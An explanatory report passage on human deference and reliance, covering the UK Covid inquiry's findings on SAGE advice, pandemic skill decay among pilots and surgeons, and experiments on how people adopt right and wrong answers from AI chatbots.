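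Some modellers did try to speed up the government's response. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) heard that Ferguson emailed a paper on the timing of restrictions to a Downing Street adviser on 10 March and was extremely keen for the prime minister to see it.

A mistaken belief about the public may have added to the delay. Officials worried about "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions and stop obeying them when they mattered most. Hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter questioning the evidence for this. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a government unit, also says the idea is at odds with behavioural science. Hallett found that several teams were advising on behaviour, that SAGE's own behavioural group was under-used, and that accountability for such advice was lacking. An unsupported idea can spread easily in those conditions,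 because each team can assume that another has checked it. Pagel cautions that nobody can know whether better advice on behaviour would have led to an earlier lockdown.

SAGE's scientific advice was also never meant to weigh deaths against lost schooling, so a minister who treated it as a complete answer would have been over-relying on it even if every projection was accurate. The inquiry found that governments had not looked seriously enough at the effects of a lockdown on jobs, vulnerable people and children. Its summary, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), adds that economic and social advice was much more opaque than scientific advice. As a result, "following the science" gave the public the misleading impression that ministers were acting on SAGE's advice alone.

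### The critics' case

Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor of evidence-based medicine who opposed lockdowns, and the epidemiologist Tom Jefferson think the Covid inquiry was itself too deferential. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), they say it often takes premises at face value. They complain that the inquiry identifies assumptions that proved wrong, such as behavioural fatigue, without asking why the government accepted them uncritically or why its advisers failed to challenge them.

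That is partly unfair, because Hallett does give reasons why scientific advice was not challenged more strongly. SAGE's chairs tended to choose experts they already knew, its minutes left out dissent, and ministers lacked the confidence to ask questions. One modeller told her that the modelling group's advice was less robust because researchers from two London universities dominated the group.

The critics have a stronger case against the inquiry's defence of the lockdown itself. The inquiry rejects the claim that the lockdown was wrong, partly because all four governments had "clear and compelling advice" to impose one. That shows that ministers acted reasonably, but clear advice isn't necessarily right; Test and Trace officials also had clear advice that PCR results were reliable.

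The inquiry's other reason is that infections would otherwise have grown until the loss of life was unacceptable. Whether that is true depends on what people would have done without an order. UnHerd (2025) accuses the inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. Such research is hard to interpret, because countries often locked down when their epidemics were already bad and people were already staying at home. But the inquiry would have been more persuasive if it had addressed that research.

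The figure of 23,000 deaths also comes from a modelled scenario, so nobody can check it against events. Hallett said that the earlier lockdown would have reduced first-wave deaths in England by 48 per cent (RNZ, 2025). As a rough check, if infections had been doubling every 3.5 days, a week's delay would have quadrupled them, and avoiding it would have prevented about 75 per cent of the later deaths. A 48 per cent reduction implies that infections only about doubled in that week. This is plausible, because on 16 March the government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and many did. The estimate therefore seems to allow for some voluntary caution, so the critics' objection applies less to it than to the 510,000 figure. It still depends on people obeying a lockdown on 16 March as well as they did a week later.

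### When ministers did not follow the advice

Ministers did not always defer to scientists. In August 2020, the Treasury subsidised restaurant meals through its Eat Out to Help Out scheme without consulting Whitty or Vallance beforehand. According to the BBC, the inquiry heard that Whitty called it "eat out to help out the virus" and that Vallance thought it highly likely to have fuelled deaths. Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, said that the scheme had prevented "devastating" job losses and had not caused the second wave.

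On 21 September 2020, SAGE advised ministers to consider a short lockdown to slow the rise in infections. The day before, Johnson had met scientists who disagreed with the mainstream advice, including Heneghan and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Johnson chose milder measures, and a national lockdown followed in November. Heneghan had attended government discussions since April, so critics of lockdown could put their case in Downing Street even though SAGE's minutes left out minority views.

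Asking for a second opinion is a sensible guard against groupthink, but a minister who can't judge between two experts may pick the one whose advice is easier to follow. Van-Tam feared something close to this. Hallett's account does not show whether Johnson was guarding against groupthink or choosing the easier advice.

In 2021, all four UK governments followed advice to delay reopening when the Delta variant emerged, so that more people could be vaccinated first. That December, ministers in England decided against a lockdown in response to the Omicron variant, and deaths stayed far below the numbers in scenarios that assumed it was as severe as Delta. Omicron turned out to be milder, although more than 30,000 people in the UK died with COVID-19 between November 2021 and June 2022.

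These cases do not show that deference was generally excessive. Ministers seem to have relied on scientists most heavily in March 2020, when they knew least, and more selectively once they understood the harms of restrictions. A more consistent problem was that ministers had trouble judging the advice, which made them liable both to accept weak claims and to reject strong ones.

### How far the public complied

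People in the UK complied with the first lockdown more than worries about fatigue had implied. For *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19 in the UK*, Jarvis and colleagues (2020) asked about 1,350 adults in late March to list everyone they had met the day before. Respondents averaged 2.8 contacts, compared with 10.8 in a survey from 2005 and 2006. Social changes over those 14 years may explain some of the fall, but the pandemic probably caused most of it.

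Adherence was much lower when the rules singled out individuals. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed 37 surveys and found that about 43 per cent of people with symptoms said they had isolated fully. People in financial hardship and key workers were less likely to do so, which suggests that cost mattered, as it probably did for users of the NHS app.

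Fatigue did occur later, but slowly. Petherick and colleagues (2021) used surveys from 14 countries and found that people gradually kept less distance from others during 2020, though more of them wore masks. Because the decline took months, it was a poor reason to postpone restrictions by a week or two, though it was a reason to plan for a long epidemic.

Surveys may overstate compliance, because people like to report that they behave well. Phone location data avoid this problem, but they don't show whether a person stayed at home to follow guidance, to obey the law or out of fear. Goolsbee and Syverson (2021), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone records of visits to more than two million American businesses to compare nearby places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, but legal orders accounted for only 7 of those points, and the fall began before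 the orders did.

This supports the critics' point that people would have cut their contacts without a lockdown. But people may have stayed at home because of warnings from scientists and officials, so it does not show that official advice was unimportant. The American figure also cannot be applied directly to the UK, where the lockdown was national and there were fewer neighbouring areas with different rules to compare.

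### Trust and political identity

Bargain and Aminjonov (2020), in *Trust and compliance to public health policies in times of COVID-19*, compared European regions using phone location data and pre-pandemic surveys of political trust. When governments tightened restrictions, people in high-trust regions cut their non-essential trips by more than people in low-trust regions did. A well-run response could not have created this trust, because the surveys came first, but the regions may have differed in other ways, such as how many people could work from home.

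In the United States, political identity made a large difference to how much people physically distanced. *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2020) is based on tracking about 15 million phones a day. Between March and May 2020, people in counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 reduced their movement and their visits to non-essential businesses by 14 per cent less than people in counties that had backed Hillary Clinton. The gap grew over time, and it remained after the researchers allowed for local cases, population density, income and age.

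County averages can't show how any one voter behaved, and they are also ambiguous evidence about deference. Trump and other Republican politicians often played down the danger, so a Republican who kept seeing friends may have been following advice from leaders he trusted. Political identity may have had more effect on whom people deferred to than on how much they deferred.

Trust in official guidance could also fall without any change in the science. In May 2020, newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had driven about 260 miles from London to Durham during the lockdown. The journey gave the public evidence about whether the people making the rules thought they had to obey them. Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, found that confidence in the government then dropped sharply in England, with no similar drop in confidence in the Scottish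 and Welsh governments.

### Cleaning surfaces after the evidence had changed

Early in the pandemic, health agencies told people to disinfect surfaces they often touched. The advice had some basis, since van Doremalen and colleagues reported in March 2020 that the virus could survive on plastic and steel for up to three days in a laboratory. Some people wiped down their groceries, which was a reasonable precaution when it took little effort and nobody knew how much risk surfaces posed.

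By July, the microbiologist Emanuel Goldman had argued in *Exaggerated risk of transmission of COVID-19 by fomites* that such experiments used far more virus than a cough would leave behind. (Fomites are objects that carry infection.) In April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said that the risk of infection from touching a contaminated surface was generally less than 1 in 10,000, and that ordinary cleaning was enough in most situations.

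Many organisations had continued to disinfect in the meantime. *COVID-19 rarely spreads through surfaces. So why are we still deep cleaning?* (Lewis, 2021) reported that New York's transport authority expected to spend close to $380 million a year on pandemic-related cleaning. When the authority asked the federal government whether to focus on airborne spread instead, officials told it to worry about surfaces too.

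The authority questioned the guidance, so its spending was not blind deference. It kept cleaning partly because its managers had little to gain from stopping. Passengers could see the cleaning and might have blamed the authority for an outbreak if it had cleaned less. Managers also had little feedback to correct the practice, because people who disinfect a train and see no outbreak can't tell whether the disinfectant made any difference. By contrast, a hospital pharmacist whose software misses a dose may find out when the patient falls ill.

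### Deferring to experts and deferring to a machine

People can question an expert in a way they can't question a decision aid. Johnson could ask Whitty how sure he was and what would change his mind, whereas a student couldn't ask the exam model why it had lowered her grade. But being able to ask helps little if people don't know what to ask, or see only an agreed set of minutes. A minister reading SAGE's conclusions with no statement of confidence was in much the same position as a radiologist reading "abnormal" on a screen.

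Experts can also notice that something has changed and say so without being asked, as Ferguson did on 10 March, whereas Ofqual's model could only apply the rules that officials had given it. But experts, unlike a spreadsheet with too few rows, may adjust their work to what they think their audience will accept. Edmunds and his colleagues spent too little time on lockdowns for that reason.

An expert's authority is also political, unlike a lateral flow test's. When ministers said they were following the science, they shared responsibility with unelected experts, some of whom then received threats and abuse. Politicians can also shift blame to software. Johnson told schoolchildren in August 2020 that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades, although officials had chosen the algorithm and its aims. Advisers, unlike software, can at least reply in public. According to East Devon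 Watch, the inquiry recommends more openness about economic and other technical advice, which would make it easier to see who had advised what.

Laboratory measures of appropriate reliance require a right answer, so they fit some of this advice better than others. There was a right answer for how fast infections were doubling in March 2020, and a researcher could in principle count how often ministers accepted a wrong estimate. But whether to close schools depended partly on how much lost education a society should accept to prevent a given number of deaths. A minister who overruled SAGE on that question might have been mistaken about the facts, or might have understood them and given more weight to children's education.

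## How fast did unused skills fade during the pandemic?

In the first eight months of the pandemic, aircraft at one international airline breached safety thresholds 44 per cent more often per flight than before. Over the next eight months the rate fell almost back to normal, although the airline was flying even less. Results for surgeons were mixed.

Bainbridge left open how long a break has to last before it affects skill. The pandemic offered a natural experiment, because airlines grounded pilots and hospitals cancelled operations for reasons unrelated to anyone's ability. But none of the studies below tested the same people at intervals while they were away, so they can show whether performance got worse, but not how much skill people lost each month.

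### What researchers knew before 2020

Airlines were already worried that automation was eroding pilots' skills. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling was closely related to how much they had flown recently. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, found that hand-flying held up better than the thinking that goes with it, so a pilot may still hold the aircraft steady but be slower to work out what to do next.

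The *Safety Issue Report* (2021), guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes a similar distinction. Pilots forget procedures quickly, especially those with many steps, but retain thoroughly practised handling skills comparatively well. Similarly, someone driving again after a year can still steer, but may try to pull away with the handbrake on. Rusty pilots also have to think about steps they once did automatically, which leaves less attention for anything unexpected. EASA considered the combination of rusty staff and new procedures particularly dangerous, and the pandemic produced both. It acknowledged that research on how complex skills decay in aviation is limited, so it drew some of its conclusions from medicine and the armed forces.

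### One airline's flight recorders

The best pandemic evidence comes from equipment that records every flight, whether or not the pilots notice a mistake. *Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety* (2022) covers 123,140 flights by one airline. It counts exceedances, which are moments when a recorded value, such as approach speed or landing force, crosses a set threshold. The airline sorts exceedances by the kind of accident they could lead to, so a "runway excursion" exceedance may be a hard or long landing by an aircraft that stayed on the runway.

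*What can we learn from severity index on flight data monitoring?* (2023) examines how serious the exceedances were on the same flights. On its scale, 0 means no risk and 100 means that someone must act immediately. A landing with a force of 2.2 g, or 2.2 times normal gravity, scores 100.

| | June 2019 to January 2020 | February to September 2020 | October 2020 to May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82,819 | 26,128 | 14,193 |
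| Exceedances | 2,915 | 1,328 | 518 |
| Exceedances per 10,000 flights | 352 | 508 | 365 |
| Average severity | 33.2 | 40.0 | 38.6 |

Runway excursion exceedances rose from 164 to 255 per 10,000 flights between the first two periods. By the third period, landings also accounted for a larger share of all exceedances than before the pandemic. One would expect this if pilots were out of practice, since landing demands both handling and anticipation.

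The severity paper's results show that severity fell only slightly, from 40.0 to 38.6, and remained significantly above its pre-pandemic level of 33.2, although the paper's summary says it returned to that level. The increase from the pre-pandemic level was also modest compared with the differences between individual events. The stage of the pandemic explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in severity.

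Exceedances on short-haul aircraft became more frequent at the start of the pandemic, then returned to their earlier level. On long-haul aircraft, the rate changed less at first and rose later. The early difference is consistent with a loss of practice, because demand for air cargo kept long-haul crews flying while short-haul crews flew little.

*Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety* also names pilots' fading knowledge of cockpit automation as a problem for airlines to address. This is a plausible inference, but the flight recorders did not measure what pilots knew about the autopilot. They captured only what the aircraft did and which controls the pilots moved.

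### Fatigue, weather and emptier skies

Lack of practice explains the rise in exceedances better than it explains the recovery. The airline's flights fell again in the third period, by almost half, so its pilots should have become rustier. The severity paper attributes the recovery to extra training and the airline's safety management. Another possibility is that fewer pilots shared the remaining flights, so each flew more often. The papers give flight totals for the airline, not for each pilot, so they cannot rule this out.

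Fatigue may explain the later rise among long-haul crews, who had been flying regularly but faced long duties, short layovers and quarantine in hotels. Stress and new health rules, including masks and gloves in the cockpit, could have affected all crews. Neither paper adjusted for weather, and the three periods cover different months of the year.

Pilots also had to fly differently because traffic was so light. Air traffic controllers could offer shortcuts to the runway, which left crews less time to lose height and speed. Whitley and Kotoky (2021), in *Pilots haven’t flown in months, and they’re making mistakes*, cite a UK figure for badly executed landings worldwide, such as those where the aircraft came in too high and too fast. These had almost tripled by May 2020, to 35 in every 1,000. Most groundings were then only about two months old, so shortcuts seem a likelier main cause than lost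 skill.

Severity scores rose for the kinds of exceedance that depend most on flying skill, but barely changed for those related to mid-air collisions, which depend more on other traffic. General stress would probably have affected both, so stress alone probably does not explain the difference. But hurried approaches could produce the same pattern as lost handling skill. Lack of practice probably contributed to the early rise, especially on short-haul flights, but the recorder data cannot show how much.

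### Why pilots' own reports cannot give a rate

American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a national database, and Whitley and Kotoky found dozens of reports from pilots who said they were out of practice. One, back after seven months, was 800 feet above the ground when he realised he had not lowered the wheels, and he broke off the landing. Another had not flown for nearly three months and forgot to switch on the heating that keeps ice off the airspeed sensors. A third tried to take off with only one engine running. He had been away with COVID-19 and wrote that his recovery was "heavy on my mind", so worry may have contributed as much as lack of practice.

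Many of these errors are forgotten steps, as expected from EASA's account, and some involve automation. A Qantas pilot told Whitley and Kotoky that colleagues returning after six months might forget to enter data into the flight computer at the right time. In Indonesia, a junior pilot who had not worked for three months failed to notice that the aircraft wasn't locked on to the airport's landing guidance, and the captain took over. Although they are only anecdotes, these accounts are the most direct evidence that pilots' skill at using cockpit automation faded.

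Rajee Olaganathan of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University used the same database to count reports that pilots or analysts had linked to poor proficiency. She found 1 in the eight months before March 2020 and 10 in the eight months after. A General Aviation News article (2021) that quotes her mentions a "50% increase in pilot errors", which must measure something else, since a rise from 1 to 10 is 900 per cent.

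Neither number of reports shows how often pilots made mistakes, because

$$\text{reports} = \text{flights} \times \text{errors per flight} \times \text{share of errors reported}$$

Suppose pilots make one error per 1,000 flights and report 1 per cent of their errors. A million flights then produce 10 reports. If the number of flights halves and pilots start to report 4 per cent of their errors, the number of reports doubles to 20, even though pilots still make one error per 1,000 flights.

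The share of errors that pilots report also depends heavily on the type of error. At the airline studied using flight-recorder data, pilots filed reports on 53.4 per cent of exceedances related to mid-air collisions but only 4.3 per cent of those related to runway excursions. They may not have known that a landing had exceeded a limit, or may not have thought it worth reporting. Their overall readiness to report did not change significantly during the pandemic, which makes that airline's reports somewhat easier to compare over time. Olaganathan's count has a further problem, because few airline pilots who landed badly before March 2020 could have blamed a long break from flying, whereas many could afterwards, when that explanation was also in the news.

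### The landing at Medan

On 15 September 2020, a Lion Air Airbus A330 with 307 passengers and 11 crew went off the edge of the runway while landing at Medan, Indonesia. According to The Japan Times (2020), one of the two pilots, a qualified captain in training on that type of aircraft, had not flown since 1 February. The other, his instructor, had flown for less than three hours in the previous 90 days. SKYbrary's *A333, Medan Indonesia, 2020* adds that the instructor had not flown from the right-hand seat, where he was sitting that day, for six months.

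AeroInside's *Lion A333 at Kuala Namu on Sep 15th 2020, temporary runway excursion* (2020) summarises the Indonesian investigators' preliminary report. The trainee was flying when the crew saw a thundercloud on the approach to the runway. He offered the controls to the instructor because of the weather and his own lack of experience on the A330, but the instructor told him to continue. The crew then switched to an approach from the other end of the runway. The instructor took over at about 1,000 feet, and the autopilot disengaged at about 500 feet, so he flew by hand for roughly a minute or less before landing. The trainee warned him that they were drifting towards the left edge, but the left wheels ran on to the grass before the instructor steered back. The aircraft broke two runway lights and cut its tyres, but nobody was hurt.

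The investigators found that the airline had struggled to keep its pilots proficient during the pandemic. That made an error more likely, but it doesn't establish what caused this one. A 16-knot wind at about 45 degrees to the runway produced a crosswind of around 11 knots, which pushed the aircraft to the left. The accounts disagree about visibility. BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A330 registered PK-LEG operated by Lion Mentari*, a notice from the French accident investigators, mentions heavy rain, while SKYbrary describes an approach in visual conditions. The late handover may have mattered more than the instructor's handling, and a crew that had flown the day before could have made the same decision.

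### Were the lapses minor?

Some people in the industry thought the danger was exaggerated. Phil Croucher, a head of pilot training quoted in The National's *With pilot errors piling up, how safe will flying be post-pandemic?*, compared flying to a language: someone out of practice loses the finer details but can still communicate. He said that forgetting a switch or a parking brake was a minor procedural error and that time away would not affect how pilots dealt with an engine failure. A source at the Royal Aeronautical Society agreed that the industry was good at handling skill fade. EASA told Whitley and Kotoky that it had found only "a small number" of incidents possibly linked to proficiency and saw no need for further action.

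They had a point about the safeguards, since airliners have two pilots and many back-up systems, and the pilot who forgot to lower the wheels still noticed in time. Croucher was less convincing about emergencies. Pilots seldom practise them outside a simulator, and handling them requires the recall and reasoning that Casner's work suggests are easier to lose. Amit Singh, a former head of training at the Indian airline IndiGo, told Whitley and Kotoky that a pilot who had been away for a long time might take seconds or even minutes longer to complete the procedure for a fire or engine failure.

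If an airline had no crashes during the pandemic, that would be little evidence that its flights stayed as safe as before, because major accidents are rare. Between 2016 and 2020, jets had about one per 5 million flights. At that rate, the airline with the flight-recorder data could expect fewer than 0.01 major accidents in its 40,321 pandemic flights. Its risk could have increased tenfold without showing in its accident record.

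### Surgeons after the shutdowns

Hospitals count complications whether or not the surgeon reports them, and they perform enough cataract operations to detect fairly small changes in how often they occur. Cataract surgery replaces the eye's cloudy lens, and a common measure of skill is how often the thin capsule behind the lens tears. *Impact of cessation of regular cataract surgery during the COVID pandemic* (Theodoraki, Naderi and colleagues, 2022) compared three periods at St Thomas' Hospital in London, where routine cataract surgery had stopped for about two months in spring 2020.

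| | Before the pandemic | After the first lockdown | During and after the second lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2,276 | 999 | 846 |
| Operations per month (approximate) | 200 | 136 | 138 |
| Operations with a torn capsule | 1.67% | 1.30% | 3.55% |

Surgeons tore 30 capsules in the last period, compared with about 14 expected at the original rate. Theodoraki and colleagues suggest that fine motor skills had deteriorated after nine months of reduced surgery. The timing does not fit this explanation well, because surgeons did no worse when they returned from the complete stop. The hospital also performed about the same number of operations per month in both pandemic periods, which were two weeks apart. Individual surgeons may still have had less practice in the last period if the hospital moved them to other work.

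Harder operations are another possible cause. Patients in the last period had worse eyesight before surgery, and some had waited almost a year, so their cataracts may have become denser. The hospital's risk scores showed no increase in difficulty, but staff did not routinely recalculate them on the day of surgery.

At other hospitals, a pause of about two months during the first shutdown had no consistent effect on complications in cataract surgery. Theodoraki and colleagues cite a study at Moorfields Eye Hospital, also in London, where the rate of torn capsules rose from 0.99 to 1.62 per cent. But in *Complications during elective cataract surgery*, the overall complication rate fell after a two-month break, though the patients treated before the break seem to have had more risk factors.

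Surgeons in Warsaw became slower after a much longer disruption. *Surgical Skill Decay as a Result of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Olszewska, Guzel et al., 2024) compared 76 keyhole gallbladder removals in the nine months before the pandemic with 72 in the nine months after Poland declared it over. During the pandemic, the department performed fewer than half its usual number. The average operation took 102.4 minutes before the pandemic and 119.9 minutes after it, even though fewer of the later patients had difficult gallbladders. Both specialists and trainees slowed down. Part of the trainees' slowdown may reflect skills they never had the chance to develop, which would be closer to upskilling inhibition than to skill decay.

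Neither complications after surgery nor mishaps during it increased significantly, though 148 operations are too few to rule out a moderate rise. The researchers treat the extra time as objective evidence of lost skill, but they also suggest that surgeons were being more careful, which may be good judgement when a surgeon knows she is out of practice.

People can also slow down for reasons other than lost skill. *Effect of Using Personal Protective Equipment during the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) done in 2019 and 2020. The average time doctors took to reach the far end of the large bowel rose from 320 seconds to 392, which the researchers attributed to the protective equipment. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, at a comparable rate in both years.

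When Qantas was planning its pilots' return, it searched the research on surgeons and concluded that fine motor skills survive long breaks better than the ability to follow procedures or apply knowledge. But *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review, found across 12 studies that time out of training affects technical skills most. These conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because the review counts everything directly involved in performing a procedure as technical, which could include remembering the next step.

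### How a layoff differs from automation

An airline can easily tell when a pilot has been away from flying, and can arrange simulator sessions or pair the returning pilot with someone who has been flying regularly. Automation takes away only part of a person's practice while they keep working, so the loss is harder to notice. A long-haul pilot's logbook may show plenty of hours but few landings, and most of those hours may have been on autopilot. Because she hasn't been away, there is no return date to prompt a check of her skills.

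Grounding and automation may also erode different skills. A grounded pilot stops doing everything, so even skills like running checklists and making radio calls fade. A pilot who uses the autopilot every day still practises those, but gets less practice at steering and at keeping track of the flight unaided. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) concluded in *Flying the Needles* that automation had eroded airline pilots' fine motor skills, which is less reassuring about hand-flying than Casner's result. The switches that pilots forgot in 2020 and 2021 are therefore a poor guide to which skills automation erodes.

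Cataract surgery at St Thomas' after the first lockdown seems a closer parallel to automation, because the surgeons as a group kept about two-thirds of their usual practice. For seven months they tore no more capsules than before. But they still performed every step of each operation. An automated system usually takes over the same steps every time, so a person can work a full week without practising them.

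People returning from a layoff also resume practising. The airline's exceedance rate recovered within months, and Olszewska and colleagues cite a survey in which New York trainees said they had regained their skills once normal surgery resumed. When a task is automated, people don't resume practising it unless somebody arranges it, and they may first need the skill when the system fails. EASA warned airlines against relying on automation to compensate for a pilot's rusty skills, because managing it takes attention that such a pilot is already short of, and because it can fail.

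The size of the pandemic effects is hard to apply to automation for similar reasons. Returning pilots and surgeons had to cope with stress, new rules and unusual conditions, which could make their loss of skill look larger than it was. But most of their breaks lasted months, while someone may work with an automated system for decades.

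## How do people rely on today's AI systems?

In a series of experiments, people who asked a chatbot for help with reasoning problems usually adopted its answers, whether right or wrong. Participants didn't ask the chatbot about nearly half of the problems, and so missed right answers it could have given them. People who supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, approve nearly every action the agent proposes but reject its plans far more often.

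These chatbots and agents run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to what a person types. Several of the experiments used models that companies have since replaced with more accurate ones, so they are a poor guide to how often today's AI is wrong, but a better one to how people respond to its mistakes.

### Consultants with GPT-4

In the best-known early experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and randomly gave some of them access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12 per cent more of the tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new shoe. They also worked 25 per cent faster on these tasks, and graders rated their work more than 40 per cent higher.

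Other consultants had to advise a company which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers chose this problem because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, as the interviews contained details that changed what the figures seemed to show. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with it.

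The consultants were skilled and doing their usual kind of work, but the result comes from a single problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 would fail at it. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could mislead consultants, but it is weak evidence of how often that happened in their ordinary work.

### Adopting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

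In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone, and 238 could consult GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to about half the questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and set to be right | 71.0% |
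| AI available and set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they adopted 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. They adopted the AI's wrong answer on about 42 per cent of all the questions where it was set to be wrong, including those on which they didn't consult it.

Many of them would have given that answer anyway, since people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Access to an AI that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, which means people got wrong about three in ten of the questions they would otherwise have got right. They consulted the AI on half of the questions, and the loss came from that half. If those questions were no harder for them than the others, the AI's wrong answers led them to miss almost 60 per cent of the ones they would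 have got right without it.

People with access to the AI still did slightly better, averaging about 51 per cent compared with 46 per cent for people working alone, because the AI's right answers helped them more than its wrong ones hurt. But their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. Confidence was not significantly lower among those who had received more wrong answers.

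### Hurry, money and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 people a 30-second limit on each question. They compared people who consulted the AI at least twice with people who consulted it once or never.

| Questions answered correctly | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the AI once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| Consulted it at least twice, AI set to be right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
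| Consulted it at least twice, AI set to be wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

When the AI was right half the time, its frequent users averaged about 50 per cent without the time limit, no better than the people who mostly ignored it. With the limit, they averaged about 42 per cent, 8 points more than the others. Even an AI that is often wrong can be worth consulting when people would otherwise have to guess in a hurry. However, participants chose how often to consult it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

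The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback would lead people to follow fewer wrong answers. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they became better at telling good advice from bad. Seeing the AI fail therefore did not produce the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

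Even so, people with payment and feedback followed 58 per cent of the wrong answers, soon after feedback had shown many of them that the AI made mistakes. Payment and feedback also did not appear to reduce the effect of wrong advice on accuracy. On a question without AI, 64 per cent of this group were correct, compared with 46 per cent on questions where the AI was set to be wrong, a gap of about 19 points. In the control group the gap was about 12 points. The unaided figures rest on one question per person, so the larger gap may not reflect a real increase.

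### Did people stop thinking?

Shaw and Nave observed people adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny in place of their own intuition or reasoning, and called this "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

The researchers inferred this difference from people's answers rather than observing it directly. When someone consulted the AI and its answer was wrong, the researchers counted it as surrender if the person adopted that answer and as offloading if the person rejected it and answered correctly. Across the three experiments, 73 per cent of these cases counted as surrender and 20 per cent as offloading. In the other 7 per cent, people rejected the AI's wrong answer but gave another wrong one.

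Someone who worked out the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, 10p, and then found that the AI agreed would count as having surrendered, even though she had thought about it. People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, and across the three experiments people who scored higher on a reasoning test followed fewer. This could mean that some people stopped thinking, but it fits equally well with everyone having thought and better reasoners more often having a right answer to compare with the AI's. The experiments are therefore strong evidence of over-reliance but weaker evidence of how people reached their answers.

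People may also lose the habit of admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. This matters because someone who admits she doesn't know which medicine is safe for a child can ask a pharmacist. The researchers chose questions on which the AI would almost always be wrong, and they note that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when its advice is usually right.

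### Doctors given faulty advice

Doctors might resist wrong advice better than people solving puzzles, especially if they have been taught how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had each completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent did.

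Half of the doctors saw the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Other doctors, who did not know which group each participant was in, then graded the reasoning.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in 3 of 6 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 90.5% | 76.1% |

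These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given faulty advice ranked the right diagnosis first about 62 per cent of the time in the other three. They would still have been right in most of those cases, but the wrong recommendations would have lowered their accuracy there by about twice as much as the table shows.

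The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. If a doctor would have missed a rare disease on her own, a faulty recommendation did not cause her to miss it. The experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with a supposed AI system has the same limitation. Bernstein's study provides a better comparison because its radiologists also read the X-rays without AI. They made more mistakes when the AI gave false results than when they worked without it.

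### When people ignore good advice

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 doctors in late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did little to improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone did considerably better than they did on the same cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who used only conventional resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

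Some of the doctors probably saw good advice and discounted it. Others may never have received it, because they might have asked GPT-4 only a narrow question about one symptom, whereas the researchers gave it the whole case with carefully written instructions. The cases were also written summaries in which someone had already picked out the relevant facts, so a model that does well on them may do worse with a patient who forgets to mention a symptom.

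Under-reliance also lowered scores in the puzzle experiments. On questions where the AI was set to be right, participants would have scored 100 per cent by always asking it and accepting its answer, but they scored 71 per cent. They lost about 4 of those 29 percentage points by rejecting right answers and the other 25 by not asking. On questions where the AI was set to be wrong, its advice lowered scores by only 14 points.

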